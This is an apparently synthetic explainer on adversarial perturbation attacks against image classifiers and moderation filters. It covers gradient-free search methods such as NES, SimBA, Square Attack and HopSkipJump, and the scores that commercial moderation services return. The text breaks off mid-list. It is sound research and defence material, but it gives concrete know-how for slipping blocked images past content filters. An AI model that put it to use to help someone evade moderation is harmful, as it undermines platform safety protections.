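# Perturbation attacks on deployed filters and face recognition, and the query search behind them

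## What is a perturbation attack, and why can a small change work?

A perturbation attack is a change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model return the answer the attacker wants. Suppose someone uploads a photograph to a service that forbids nudity. The service's image classifier gives it a high nudity score, so the service blocks it. The user then changes the colour values of the pixels by amounts a viewer would hardly notice and uploads the picture again. The score now falls below the service's limit and the picture goes online, although a human moderator would have blocked both versions. The user did not break into the service or alter its software.

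Researchers also call this an evasion attack, and call the altered input an adversarial example. The classifier in the case above is a filter, a model that sorts inputs into allowed and blocked. Other filters look for insults in comments or malicious code in files. Face recognition has the same weakness, but there an attacker may want the system to miss a face or match it to someone else's.

### Access, search and measurement

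How hard the attack is depends largely on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients from them. A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise or lower the score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, and each input with its answer is called a query. The user with the photograph had black-box access and got through on the second query, which is unrealistically lucky, because an attacker normally has to search.

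If the service returns a confidence number, such as 0.83 for nudity, the attacker can run a score-based search, trying changes and checking whether each one raises or lowers the number. If the service returns only a verdict, as many do, the attacker must run a decision-based search, also called a hard-label attack, which uses only the final label. The attacker then works near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's decision changes, because only there can a small change to the input change the label. The filter will flag some of these queries as bad, and the service may slow down or ban an account that sends too many flagged queries.

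An attacker can also develop most of the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker owns and has full white-box access to. This method relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to work on another.

Perturbation size is the distance between the altered input and the original, and researchers commonly measure it in two ways. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write L-infinity limits as fractions of 255. A limit of 4/255 lets every value move by up to four steps. The two measures can rank the same pair of changes differently. Turning a single colour value from zero to full gives a size of 1 under both measures. Moving all 150,528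 values of a standard 224-by-224 colour image by 4/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.016 but an L2 size of about 6.1.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs the model originally judged correctly (or blocked) whose decision the attack changes. The rate means little unless it is reported with the permitted perturbation size and the number of queries. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for sequences typical of a search. An adaptive attack is designed around a known defence, so it is a much harder test of that defence than an attack that predates it.

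### A failure without a break-in

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, catalogues these failures to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. It lists eleven intentional failures, meaning those caused by an adversary, and perturbation is the first. Its examples of perturbation include noise that changes the reading of an X-ray from normal to abnormal, altered characters that make a translation system drop a word, and a speech recording that a system transcribes as a completely different text.

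Poisoning, in which the attacker puts false or chosen examples into a model's training data, is second in the catalogue. It changes the model before anyone uses it, while a perturbation attack leaves the model unchanged and alters only its input. Siva Kumar and colleagues list adversarial examples in the physical world separately, as the seventh entry. These include eyewear whose printed pattern causes errors in face recognition. The attacker controls an object in front of a camera but cannot directly control the pixels that the model receives.

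The catalogue records for each entry whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. The first seven entries, including perturbation, are marked "no", and the last four, which include tampering with a model that others will download, are marked "yes". In a perturbation attack, the attacker prepares the altered picture offline and submits it through the same form as everyone else, with no special privileges. Passwords and permissions, the usual tools of computer security, therefore don't stop him. The "no" is a technical judgement and leaves the legal question open. Siva Kumar and colleagues class perturbation as a breach of integrity, which they define as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. That term fits a little awkwardly, because the attacker modifies only his own picture.

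The catalogue also covers unintended failures, such as common corruption, where a model goes wrong on tilted, zoomed or noisy images. Experiments from 2013 and 2014, and some simple arithmetic, give strong reasons to think that a perturbation attack is a different problem, and that a filter which handles grainy photographs well may not withstand one.

### From spam to neural networks

Spam filters were the first to face this problem on a large scale. At a spam conference in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming, who had written a spam filter himself, described how to get past one. According to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times and added a fixed number of random words to each copy. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best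 set of words to add. His method already had most of the parts of a modern attack: many queries, yes-or-no answers, and a model that the attacker trains on those answers.

Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, presented more formal work that he, Nilesh Dalvi and others did that year. He pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that data are generated independently of the person mining them. Spammers and fraudsters break that assumption by altering their data to produce false negatives, and the only remedy then in use was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly. Dalvi's group modelled the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, an approach that *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, called pioneering. The attacker in that game knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*,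 thought this unrealistic and made learning about the classifier part of the attacker's task. They also measured the attacker's changes with a cost function, which plays the same role as perturbation size does for images. It adds up how far the attacker has moved every feature from the version he would have liked to send.

Readers can see the padding in a spam message, but the change that fools an image classifier can be nearly invisible. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and treated finding them as an optimisation problem. The researchers looked for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard gradient-based optimiser. This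 worked for every network they studied and every image they tried. They made one well-known image network label a varied set of photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion over 64 examples of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect unless its direction is also known. In one comparison using images of handwritten digits, chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large, made the digits hardly legible to people, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

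Szegedy and colleagues also tested the examples made for one model on other models. The second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair, and some examples still transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Szegedy's group described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of images, hard to find by random sampling. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed instead that adversarial examples occur throughout that space and can be reached by changing an image in the right direction.

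### Why small changes add up

The argument is easiest to follow for a filter that computes its score as a weighted sum, w·x, multiplying each input value by a weight fixed in training and adding the products. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and the attacker can change each input by at most 4/255, or about 0.0157.

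One such change moves the score by 0.0000157, which is nothing. But the attacker may choose the sign of each change separately. To bring the score down, he lowers every input whose weight is positive and raises every input whose weight is negative. All the tiny effects then point the same way, and they sum to

150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.36.

Now let a coin toss decide each sign. About half of the effects push the score up, half push it down, and they nearly cancel. What is left over typically grows with the square root of the number of terms, and the square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the score moves by roughly

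388 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006.

Both changes have the same L-infinity size and the same L2 size. One has 388 times the effect of the other. (The figure of 2.36 depends on the assumed weights, which in a real filter would vary. With weights of equal size the ratio depends only on the number of inputs.)

In many classifiers the score is a log-odds, which a standard formula converts to a probability, and on that scale 2.36 is a large change. A picture with a score of 1.2 has a nudity probability of about 77%. Subtracting 2.36 from the score lowers the probability to about 24%, while subtracting 0.006 leaves it at about 77%. To get the larger drop by tossing coins, an attacker would need a result 388 standard deviations from the average, which no feasible number of queries would make likely.

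A search exploits this gap, and the attacker needs only part of it. With 55% of the signs right and 45% wrong, the score moves by a tenth of the maximum, about 0.24, which is still about 39 times what signs chosen by coin toss achieve. Each query that shows whether a batch of changes helped or hurt lets the attacker raise the share of correct signs a little. A surrogate model can also supply a good first guess at the signs if its weights resemble the target's.

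Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the maximum shift as εmn, where ε is the largest change to any one input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The shift grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. A handwritten-digit image of 28 by 28 grey pixels has 784 inputs, and at that size chosen signs produce a shift only 28 times as large as random signs do. The effect seems so odd partly because people have little experience of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

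Most real filters are neural networks, whose score is not a plain weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks still behave enough like one for a small change to work, because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They tested this with a deliberately crude attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input once, keeps only its sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in that direction. A single straight step should often fail if networks curve sharply, but it seldom did. On handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On small colour photographs, with an ε of 0.1 after the pixels were rescaled, the error rate was 87.15%. Training digit networks on images with random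 noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with error rates under attack of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random noise has, on average, no component along the weights, so training on it seldom exposes the network to the changes that an attacker would pick.

The linear account also offers a reasonable explanation of transfer. A perturbation only has to point roughly along the gradient, so a broad range of directions works, and two models that have learned similar weights from similar data will share much of that range. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples made on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier and a strongly non-linear model. When the linear classifier and the deep network both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the non-linear model and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The researchers conceded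 that linearity did not account for all of the shared mistakes.

A direct objection to this linear account is that many networks are linear only in pieces. Within a small region the score is an exact weighted sum, but the weights change at the region's border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports exactly where these regions fall along the line from an image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many of them, and more densely in the direction of the fast gradient sign method than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. It does falsify the strict form, in which the network is a single linear function over the whole distance. It doesn't change the success rates of the one-step attack, which would make sense if the weights in neighbouring regions mostly kept the same signs. The arithmetic above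 is best taken as a rough model of why many small changes can add up, and is a poor guide to exactly how far a given network's score will move.

### What the sensitive directions contain

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave an explanation, which most later work has had to address, of why a network trained on photographs becomes sensitive to patterns that people cannot see. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use any pattern that predicts the label, and it won't favor a visible tail or ear over a faint texture that predicts the label just as well.

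They made this precise for a two-class problem in which the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. It is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps on ordinary data, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

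The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, the researchers picked another class at random, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the new labels would all look wrong, with a picture of a dog labelled "ship", for example. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for the same kind of network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the classes that also holds for unaltered photographs.

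To test whether a trace of the visible content had helped, the researchers ran a second version in which they chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog became a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes from such data would label real dogs as cats and do worse than chance. The trained network actually scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect is reproducible, though somewhat weaker in the second version.

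This account also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models. Models trained independently on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features for one model will reverse them for another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled data, and adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that data.

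In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, too narrow to count as "useful". They built one data set containing only robust features and another containing only non-robust features, and trained on each using ordinary supervised learning from labels and three methods that learn from images without labels. They divided each accuracy by what the same method achieves on full images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the non-robust features scored 0.645 under supervised learning but 0.074 and 0.141 under two of the label-free methods. The robust features scored between 0.672 and 0.880 across all four methods. Li and colleagues had extracted both data sets from supervised models, which may have biased the test, though the robust features came from the same kind of source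 and still scored well with every method. Their objection is more about what the features are than whether an attacker can use them, since a filter trained on labelled examples of allowed and forbidden content uses supervised learning, where the shortcuts do work.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of features people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a defender could not simply remove the non-robust features from the training data and keep the rest.

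Crawford and colleagues raise a different objection that matters more for attackers. They argue that some adversarial examples, which they call adversarial bugs, use no predictive feature and instead exploit irregular blind spots in one particular trained network. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such causes in a footnote. To identify bugs, Crawford's group trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far the perturbation changed the copies' joint output. A change close to zero marks a bug, because it shows that the perturbation's effect is specific to the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 3/255, 39.6% of the successful attacks changed the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal distance between the two classes. The share was 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

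The smallest perturbations often work on only one network, while slightly larger ones mostly exploit features that other networks share. An attacker who computes a perturbation on a surrogate model needs those shared features. An attacker who queries the target can also exploit weaknesses unique to it, although perturbations that do so seem fragile. The researchers built examples designed not to fool the copies, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Of these examples, 85.7% went back to the original label, while 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one.

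Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the underlying cause. They suggest superposition, in which a network packs more features into its internal activations than it has dimensions for, so that changing one feature also affects others. In small artificial networks, they could raise or lower robustness by changing the amount of superposition. For a full-sized image network, they report only the reverse, that training for robustness changed the superposition. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues instead that the cause is geometric. In its account, the set of images a network assigns to a class has vastly more dimensions than the set a person would assign to it, so any image lies close to images that the network would put in each of the other classes. By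 that measure, even highly robust networks remain exponentially far from human perception.

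## How is a perturbation found when the system returns a score?

Suppose the nudity filter returns its score f with every picture. The attacker has a blocked picture x and wants a change δ that brings f(x + δ) below the service's limit. He may not change any input value by more than ε, and every value must stay between 0 and 1, or the result is no longer an image. So the problem is to

minimise f(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

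using only the values of f that the queries return. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from this kind of search, adds a budget of n queries, after which the attack counts as a failure. When a classifier has many labels, researchers often replace f with the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The attack has worked once the margin falls below zero.

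### One input at a time

The simplest way to find the direction of descent is to test each input separately. The attacker raises input i by a small amount h and queries, lowers it by h and queries again, and computes

(f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ stands for a change to input i alone. This is a finite difference, an estimate of how steeply the score changes with that input.

Suppose a picture has two inputs, both at 0.5, and a score of 0.70. Unknown to the attacker, the score rises by 3 per unit of the first input and falls by 1 per unit of the second. Raising and then lowering the first input by h = 0.01 gives scores of 0.73 and 0.67, so the estimated slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3. Doing the same to the second gives 0.69 and 0.71, a slope of −1. If each input can change by at most ε = 0.05, the attacker can reduce the score to 0.50 by lowering the first input to 0.45 and raising the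 second to 0.55.

That took four queries. For a picture with 150,528 inputs, one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps, each with a new gradient.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) also uses finite differences but does not estimate the full gradient before each update. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means optimising from function values alone. The attack picks 128 input values at random, uses two queries on each, adjusts those 128 and then picks another batch. It works with the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often gives one label nearly all the probability, and that label's score would otherwise dominate the rest.

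They also made the search space smaller. The network they attacked, Inception v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 inputs. They searched for a noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarged it to cover the picture. For difficult images, they increased the pattern's resolution in stages and concentrated the search on regions where earlier changes had been largest.

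On small images, ZOO nearly matched a white-box attack. It changed the label of every CIFAR-10 image tested, with an average L2 perturbation size of 0.20, against 0.18 for the white-box method. The best attack through a surrogate model succeeded on 76.1%. Attacking the large network took many more queries. In one deliberately hard case, the goal was to make the network label a bagel image "grand piano", which it had initially given a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries at two per estimate. It failed without the staged growth of the pattern.

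### Many inputs at once

Testing inputs separately is wasteful because one query can carry information about all of them. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used this through natural evolution strategies, or NES, a general method for optimising without gradients. (Andrew Ilyas also led the 2019 work on non-robust features.) The attacker draws N random directions u₁, …, u_N, each a list of random numbers with one entry per input, and queries a small distance σ forwards and backwards along each. The gradient estimate is

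ĝ = (1 / 2σN) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

Each difference in brackets, divided by 2σ, is the slope of the score along one random direction. The formula multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. The attacker then moves each input value a small step in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in ĝ, clips any value outside the permitted range, and repeats the process.

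On the two-input picture, let σ be 0.01 and the first direction be (1.2, −0.5). The two queries return 0.741 and 0.659, so the slope is 0.082/0.02 = 4.1 and the estimate is 4.1 × (1.2, −0.5) = (4.92, −2.05). Both signs are correct. A second direction, (0.8, 0.6), gives scores of 0.718 and 0.682, so the slope is 1.8 and the estimate is (1.44, 1.08). The second sign of this estimate is wrong, but the average of the two estimates, (3.18, −0.485), has both signs correct.

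With two inputs this saves no queries, since two pairs use the same four queries as finite differences. It saves queries when there are many inputs, because the attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. Against Inception v3, which has 268,203 inputs, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries, or 5,775 pairs. If the score were a weighted sum with weights of equal size, averaging 5,775 pairs would get only about 56% of the signs right, but that would be enough to produce about 12% of the largest possible shift. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar experimental findings that an attack can succeed on more than 70% of images if it recovers the signs of the top 20% to 30% of gradients.

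Some attacks need many more queries than the median. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reported a mean of 24,780 queries on the same type of network. In a test on ten images, finding perturbations that still worked when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction took an average of 3.78 million queries.

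### Keeping whatever lowers the score

The next methods did not estimate gradients. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which draws a direction from a fixed set, adds a small step along it to the input and queries the system. If the score falls, SimBA keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too, it drops the direction and draws another.

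On the two-input picture with a step of 0.05, SimBA first raises the first input and gets a score of 0.85, which is worse, so it lowers that input instead, gets 0.55 and keeps the change. It then raises the second input, gets 0.50 and keeps that change too. It reaches the same point as before in three queries, the last two of which also updated the picture. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, SimBA needed an average of 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

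The directions are at right angles to one another and the attack never uses one twice, so steps cannot cancel. After T kept steps of length s, the L2 size of the change is therefore s√T. For example, 400 steps of 0.2 give a size of 4.

The choice of directions makes a large difference. Of directions that each changed a single colour value of a single pixel, 73% lowered the score when added or subtracted, compared with 98% of directions that were broad, smooth waves of brightness across the picture. The waves were therefore faster on most images. When the goal was a particular wrong label, however, they still failed on about 2.5% of images after 60,000 queries, while single pixels were slower but always succeeded.

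*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) follows the same rule of keeping a change only if it helps, but makes larger changes. The attack starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down at random by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, sets the whole square to either +ε or −ε from the original picture. It keeps the new square if the margin falls and otherwise restores what was there. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule.

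Nearly every input is always at its limit, where it shifts a weighted sum the most. Squares suit many image networks because a convolutional network passes small square windows over the picture, and a square patch completely covers more of these windows than other shapes of the same area. In a test on one network, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took an average of 401 queries. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour within each square reduced it to 73.

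Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works on models whose gradients are misleading. On a digit classifier trained to resist perturbations, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0% at an L2 limit of 2.5. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in a single run, without access to the model's parameters.

The main published results on large photographs are as follows. Both target networks are ordinary image classifiers without special defences.

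| Method | Year | Network and goal | Perturbation size | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 2017 | Inception v3, any wrong label | average L2 1.20 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES | 2018 | Inception v3, a chosen label | L-infinity at most 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| SimBA, single pixels | 2019 | ResNet-50, any wrong label | average L2 3.98 | 98.6% | mean 1,665, median 944 |
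| SimBA, smooth waves | 2019 | ResNet-50, any wrong label | average L2 3.06 | 97.8% | mean 1,283, median 582 |
| Square Attack | 2019 | Inception v3, any wrong label | L-infinity at most 0.05 | 99.7% | mean 197, median 24 |
| Square Attack | 2019 | ResNet-50, any wrong label | L-infinity at most 0.05 | 100% | mean 73, median 11 |

(The ZOO figure is the limit of 1,500 iterations, converted at two queries per estimate.)

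The rows are not directly comparable, because NES had to reach a chosen label, which is harder than reaching any wrong one. When Guo and colleagues set both methods to reach chosen labels on ResNet-50, NES needed an average of 20,614 queries and SimBA with single pixels needed 7,899, a much narrower gap than in the table. Results also depend on the size limit. When Andriushchenko and colleagues capped the L2 size at 5, SimBA with smooth waves failed on 12.7% of images for ResNet-50, while Square Attack failed on 0.7%. The rows for "any wrong label" are more relevant to someone who wants a blocked picture to pass, since any verdict except "blocked" will do.

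### Which methods lead now

The leading attack for 2025 and 2026 is harder to identify. *BlackboxBench* (2023) tested score-based attacks in 988 pairings, using common measures of success and query count, but it predates the newest methods. Recent defence papers still treat the older attacks as the standard ones to defend against. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) divides score-based attacks into gradient estimation and random search, and illustrates both with work from 2018 to 2020. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the rule of keeping a change if it helps as common, and considers score-based attacks generally stronger than those that see only the label. NES and Square Attack thus remain the reference points, though this may partly reflect habit, since new defences have to be tested against the same attacks as earlier ones.

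Newer designs combine queries with image generators. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) steers a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in stages, towards an image that the target misjudges. In a simplified example with 100 samples, plain NES with eight queries per stage fooled the target in 10% of runs, because each stage pulled the sample back towards its original class. A method the paper calls ATG succeeded in every run. This one illustrative example can't rank the methods, but it suggests that adding an older search to a generator may not be enough.

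### Google Cloud Vision, with only part of the scores

All of these methods assume that the attacker can see the score he wants to change. Ilyas and colleagues chose a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision, where he could not. The service attached descriptive labels to pictures, choosing from several thousand, and Google published no full list of them. It returned only a handful of labels per picture, and the number varied. The confidence attached to each label did not seem to be a probability.

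The researchers took a photograph of skiers, which the service labelled "skiing" and "ski", among other things, and tried to make the service return "dog" instead. Because "dog" was not among the labels returned for that photograph, they had no score to raise and could not tell whether a small change to the picture had helped.

They solved this by starting from the other end, with a photograph of a dog. The service labelled it "dog" and returned a confidence, so the attackers had a number to work with. They then moved the picture towards the skiers in two alternating steps:

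1. They tightened the limit on how far any pixel could differ from the skiing photograph, as far as they could while "dog" stayed on the returned list.
2. They estimated the gradient of the "dog" score with NES and changed the picture to raise that score, which made room for the next tightening.

If a change knocked "dog" off the list, the algorithm tried a smaller one. If even a very small change failed, it loosened the limit slightly and continued more slowly. The final picture looked like the skiers, and no pixel value differed from the original photograph by more than 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. The service labeled it "dog" with 91% confidence, "dog like mammal" with 87%, and "snow" with 84%.

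This was a demonstration on a single picture, at twice the perturbation size allowed in the laboratory tests. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019), which dates the attack to December 2017, estimates that it took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. The controlled test against Inception v3 is better evidence of reliability. With access only to the top label and its score, the same algorithm made the model assign a chosen label to 93.6% of 1,000 images, using a median of 49,624 queries. Hiding the other scores increased the number of queries about fourfold but barely reduced the success rate.

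Removing a label is easier than adding one because the attacker can see the existing label's score from the start. In the earlier version of their work, Ilyas and colleagues used NES on a photograph of a rifle to lower the highest score the service gave any gun-related label. Guo and colleagues later used SimBA to try to remove the top three labels from each of 50 random pictures. It succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries, and in one case labels for camera equipment were replaced by "weapon" and "gun". Both attacks targeted Google's general labelling service, so the results don't give a success rate for its explicit-content filter.

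### What moderation services reveal today

Commercial moderation services differ in how much of the score they return. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, an audit of how three of them cope with simple image changes, describe their answers:

- OpenAI's omni-moderation returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a confidence score for each category. For images, the categories include sexual content, violence and self-harm.
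- Amazon Rekognition returns labels from a three-level hierarchy, such as "Explicit Nudity" or "Graphic Violence", each with a confidence score.
- Google Cloud SafeSearch rates five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) by likelihood, in words that run from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

OpenAI's system returns its answer in the form that every method in this section needs. Amazon's returns something close to the partial scores in the skiing attack, but an attacker trying to remove a label can still watch its confidence fall until the label disappears, at which point the attack has succeeded.

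Google's scale has only five levels, so it can hide small differences in score. In the two-input example, NES estimated its first slope from scores of 0.741 and 0.659. If a service reported both as "likely", the difference would be zero and the attacker would learn nothing from the two queries. The attacker would have to take larger steps or stay close to a border between two levels, much like someone who sees only a verdict. Coarse scores should therefore increase the number of queries a score-based search needs, but how much protection a service gains by hiding its scores depends on how well label-only search works.

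A service gives these answers to its paying or registered customers. A person who uploads a picture to a platform that relies on such a service may see only whether the picture went online. They could still run a score-based search if they knew which service the platform used and could open an account there, provided that the platform passed pictures on unchanged and applied a similar threshold.

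## How is one found when the system answers only yes or no?

Without a score, an attacker learns almost nothing from a query far from the decision boundary about which way to change the input. He can still find a small change that works, as researchers proved for simple filters well before anyone tried it on neural networks.

### What the theory promises

Lowd and Meek required only that the attacker find an allowed input whose cost was within a chosen factor of the lowest possible, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features. Doubling the features then multiplies the number of queries by some fixed factor, whereas exponential growth would square it. They gave algorithms that do this for linear filters and tested them on spam data.

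A small example shows why linear filters are easy to evade. Suppose a blocked message scores 2 points over the threshold, and three of its features have weights of 4, 1 and −2. The attacker can remove the excess by lowering the first feature by 0.5, lowering the second by 2 or raising the third by 1. The smallest total change alters only the first feature, because each unit of change there moves the score most. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but he can find the three distances by trial and take the shortest. Under an L-infinity limit, which restricts only the largest change to any one feature, the best attack changes all three.

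In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the result to filters for which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. These include linear filters and detectors that accept everything within a sphere around normal behaviour.

The attacker starts with an upper cost, at which he already has an allowed input, and a lower cost, below which he knows that everything is blocked. He then tests the cost halfway between them. If the blocked set is convex, he can do this by changing one feature at a time, once up and once down, by the full amount that the cost permits. If any of these inputs gets through, the halfway cost becomes the new upper bound. If none does, every mixture of them is also blocked because the set is convex. Those mixtures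 cover everything at that cost or less, so the halfway cost becomes the new lower bound. With 1,000 features, each round takes at most 2,000 queries, and ten rounds reduce the gap to less than a thousandth of its original width. If he only wants a cost within 10% of the minimum, and his starting bounds differ by a factor of 100, six rounds are enough when he tests the geometric mean each time.

The attacker needs only one good point on the filter's boundary and never learns the boundary's full shape. Reconstructing a convex boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Even for linear filters, Nelson and colleagues' method needed fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's, which did reconstruct the boundary.

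These guarantees assume a filter that always gives the same answer to the same input, and an attacker who can submit any combination of features. Nelson and colleagues also ignored the attacker's need to stay unnoticed. With an image network, neither the allowed nor the blocked pictures necessarily form a convex set, so the guarantees no longer hold. Practical attacks still use the same basic step of halving a gap.

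### Turning a verdict into a distance

Let x be the blocked picture and v a direction in which to change it. Define

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which x + r·v gets a different verdict.

g(v) is the distance from the original picture to the decision boundary in direction v. The attacker looks for the direction in which g is smallest, and he can measure g with yes-or-no answers alone. Suppose the picture passes at distance 1 and the boundary lies at 0.368, which he doesn't know. In his first four queries, the filter passes the picture at 0.5, blocks it at 0.25, passes it at 0.375 and blocks it at 0.3125, so the boundary must lie between 0.3125 and 0.375. Each query halves the interval, so after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide, just under 0.001.

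Liu and colleagues say that reaching the same precision in practice usually takes about 20 queries per direction. If the line crosses the boundary several times, binary search finds one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

In the two-input picture from the score-based examples, the score was 0.70. It rose by 3 per unit of the first input and fell by 1 per unit of the second. Suppose the service blocks anything above 0.60. In direction (−1, +1), the score falls by 4 per unit, so g is 0.025. In direction (−1, −1), it falls by 2 per unit, so g is 0.05. In direction (+1, +1), it rises and the picture never passes. The attacker sees none of these scores, but ranking the directions by distance still gives the correct order.

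If the boundary is flat near the picture, there is a simple formula for the straight-line distance,

g(v) = R / cos θ,

where R is the shortest distance to the boundary and θ is the angle between v and the shortest route. For a random direction among 150,528 inputs, the cosine is typically about 1/388 in size. The attacker would have to go about 388 times as far as necessary, and half of the time he would be heading away from the boundary.

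### Following the boundary

The Boundary Attack (2018) starts from a picture that already passes, such as random noise or an unrelated photograph, much as the attack on Google Cloud Vision started from a picture of a dog. At each step it changes the picture at random while keeping it about the same distance from the blocked original, then moves it slightly closer. If the result still passes, the attack continues from there. Otherwise it discards the step and tries another. The picture gradually moves along the boundary between passing and blocked images and comes to resemble the original.

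This attack is slow because it doesn't estimate where the boundary leads. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that it needed more than 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on ImageNet, the standard collection of large photographs. Later methods reduced this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

HopSkipJump (2020) chooses its steps by estimating the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The attack repeats three operations:

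1. It uses binary search between the passing picture and the original to find a passing picture very close to the boundary.
2. It submits n copies of that picture, each shifted a small distance in its own random direction uᵢ. It sets φᵢ to +1 if the copy passes and −1 if it doesn't, and computes (1/n) · Σ φᵢuᵢ.
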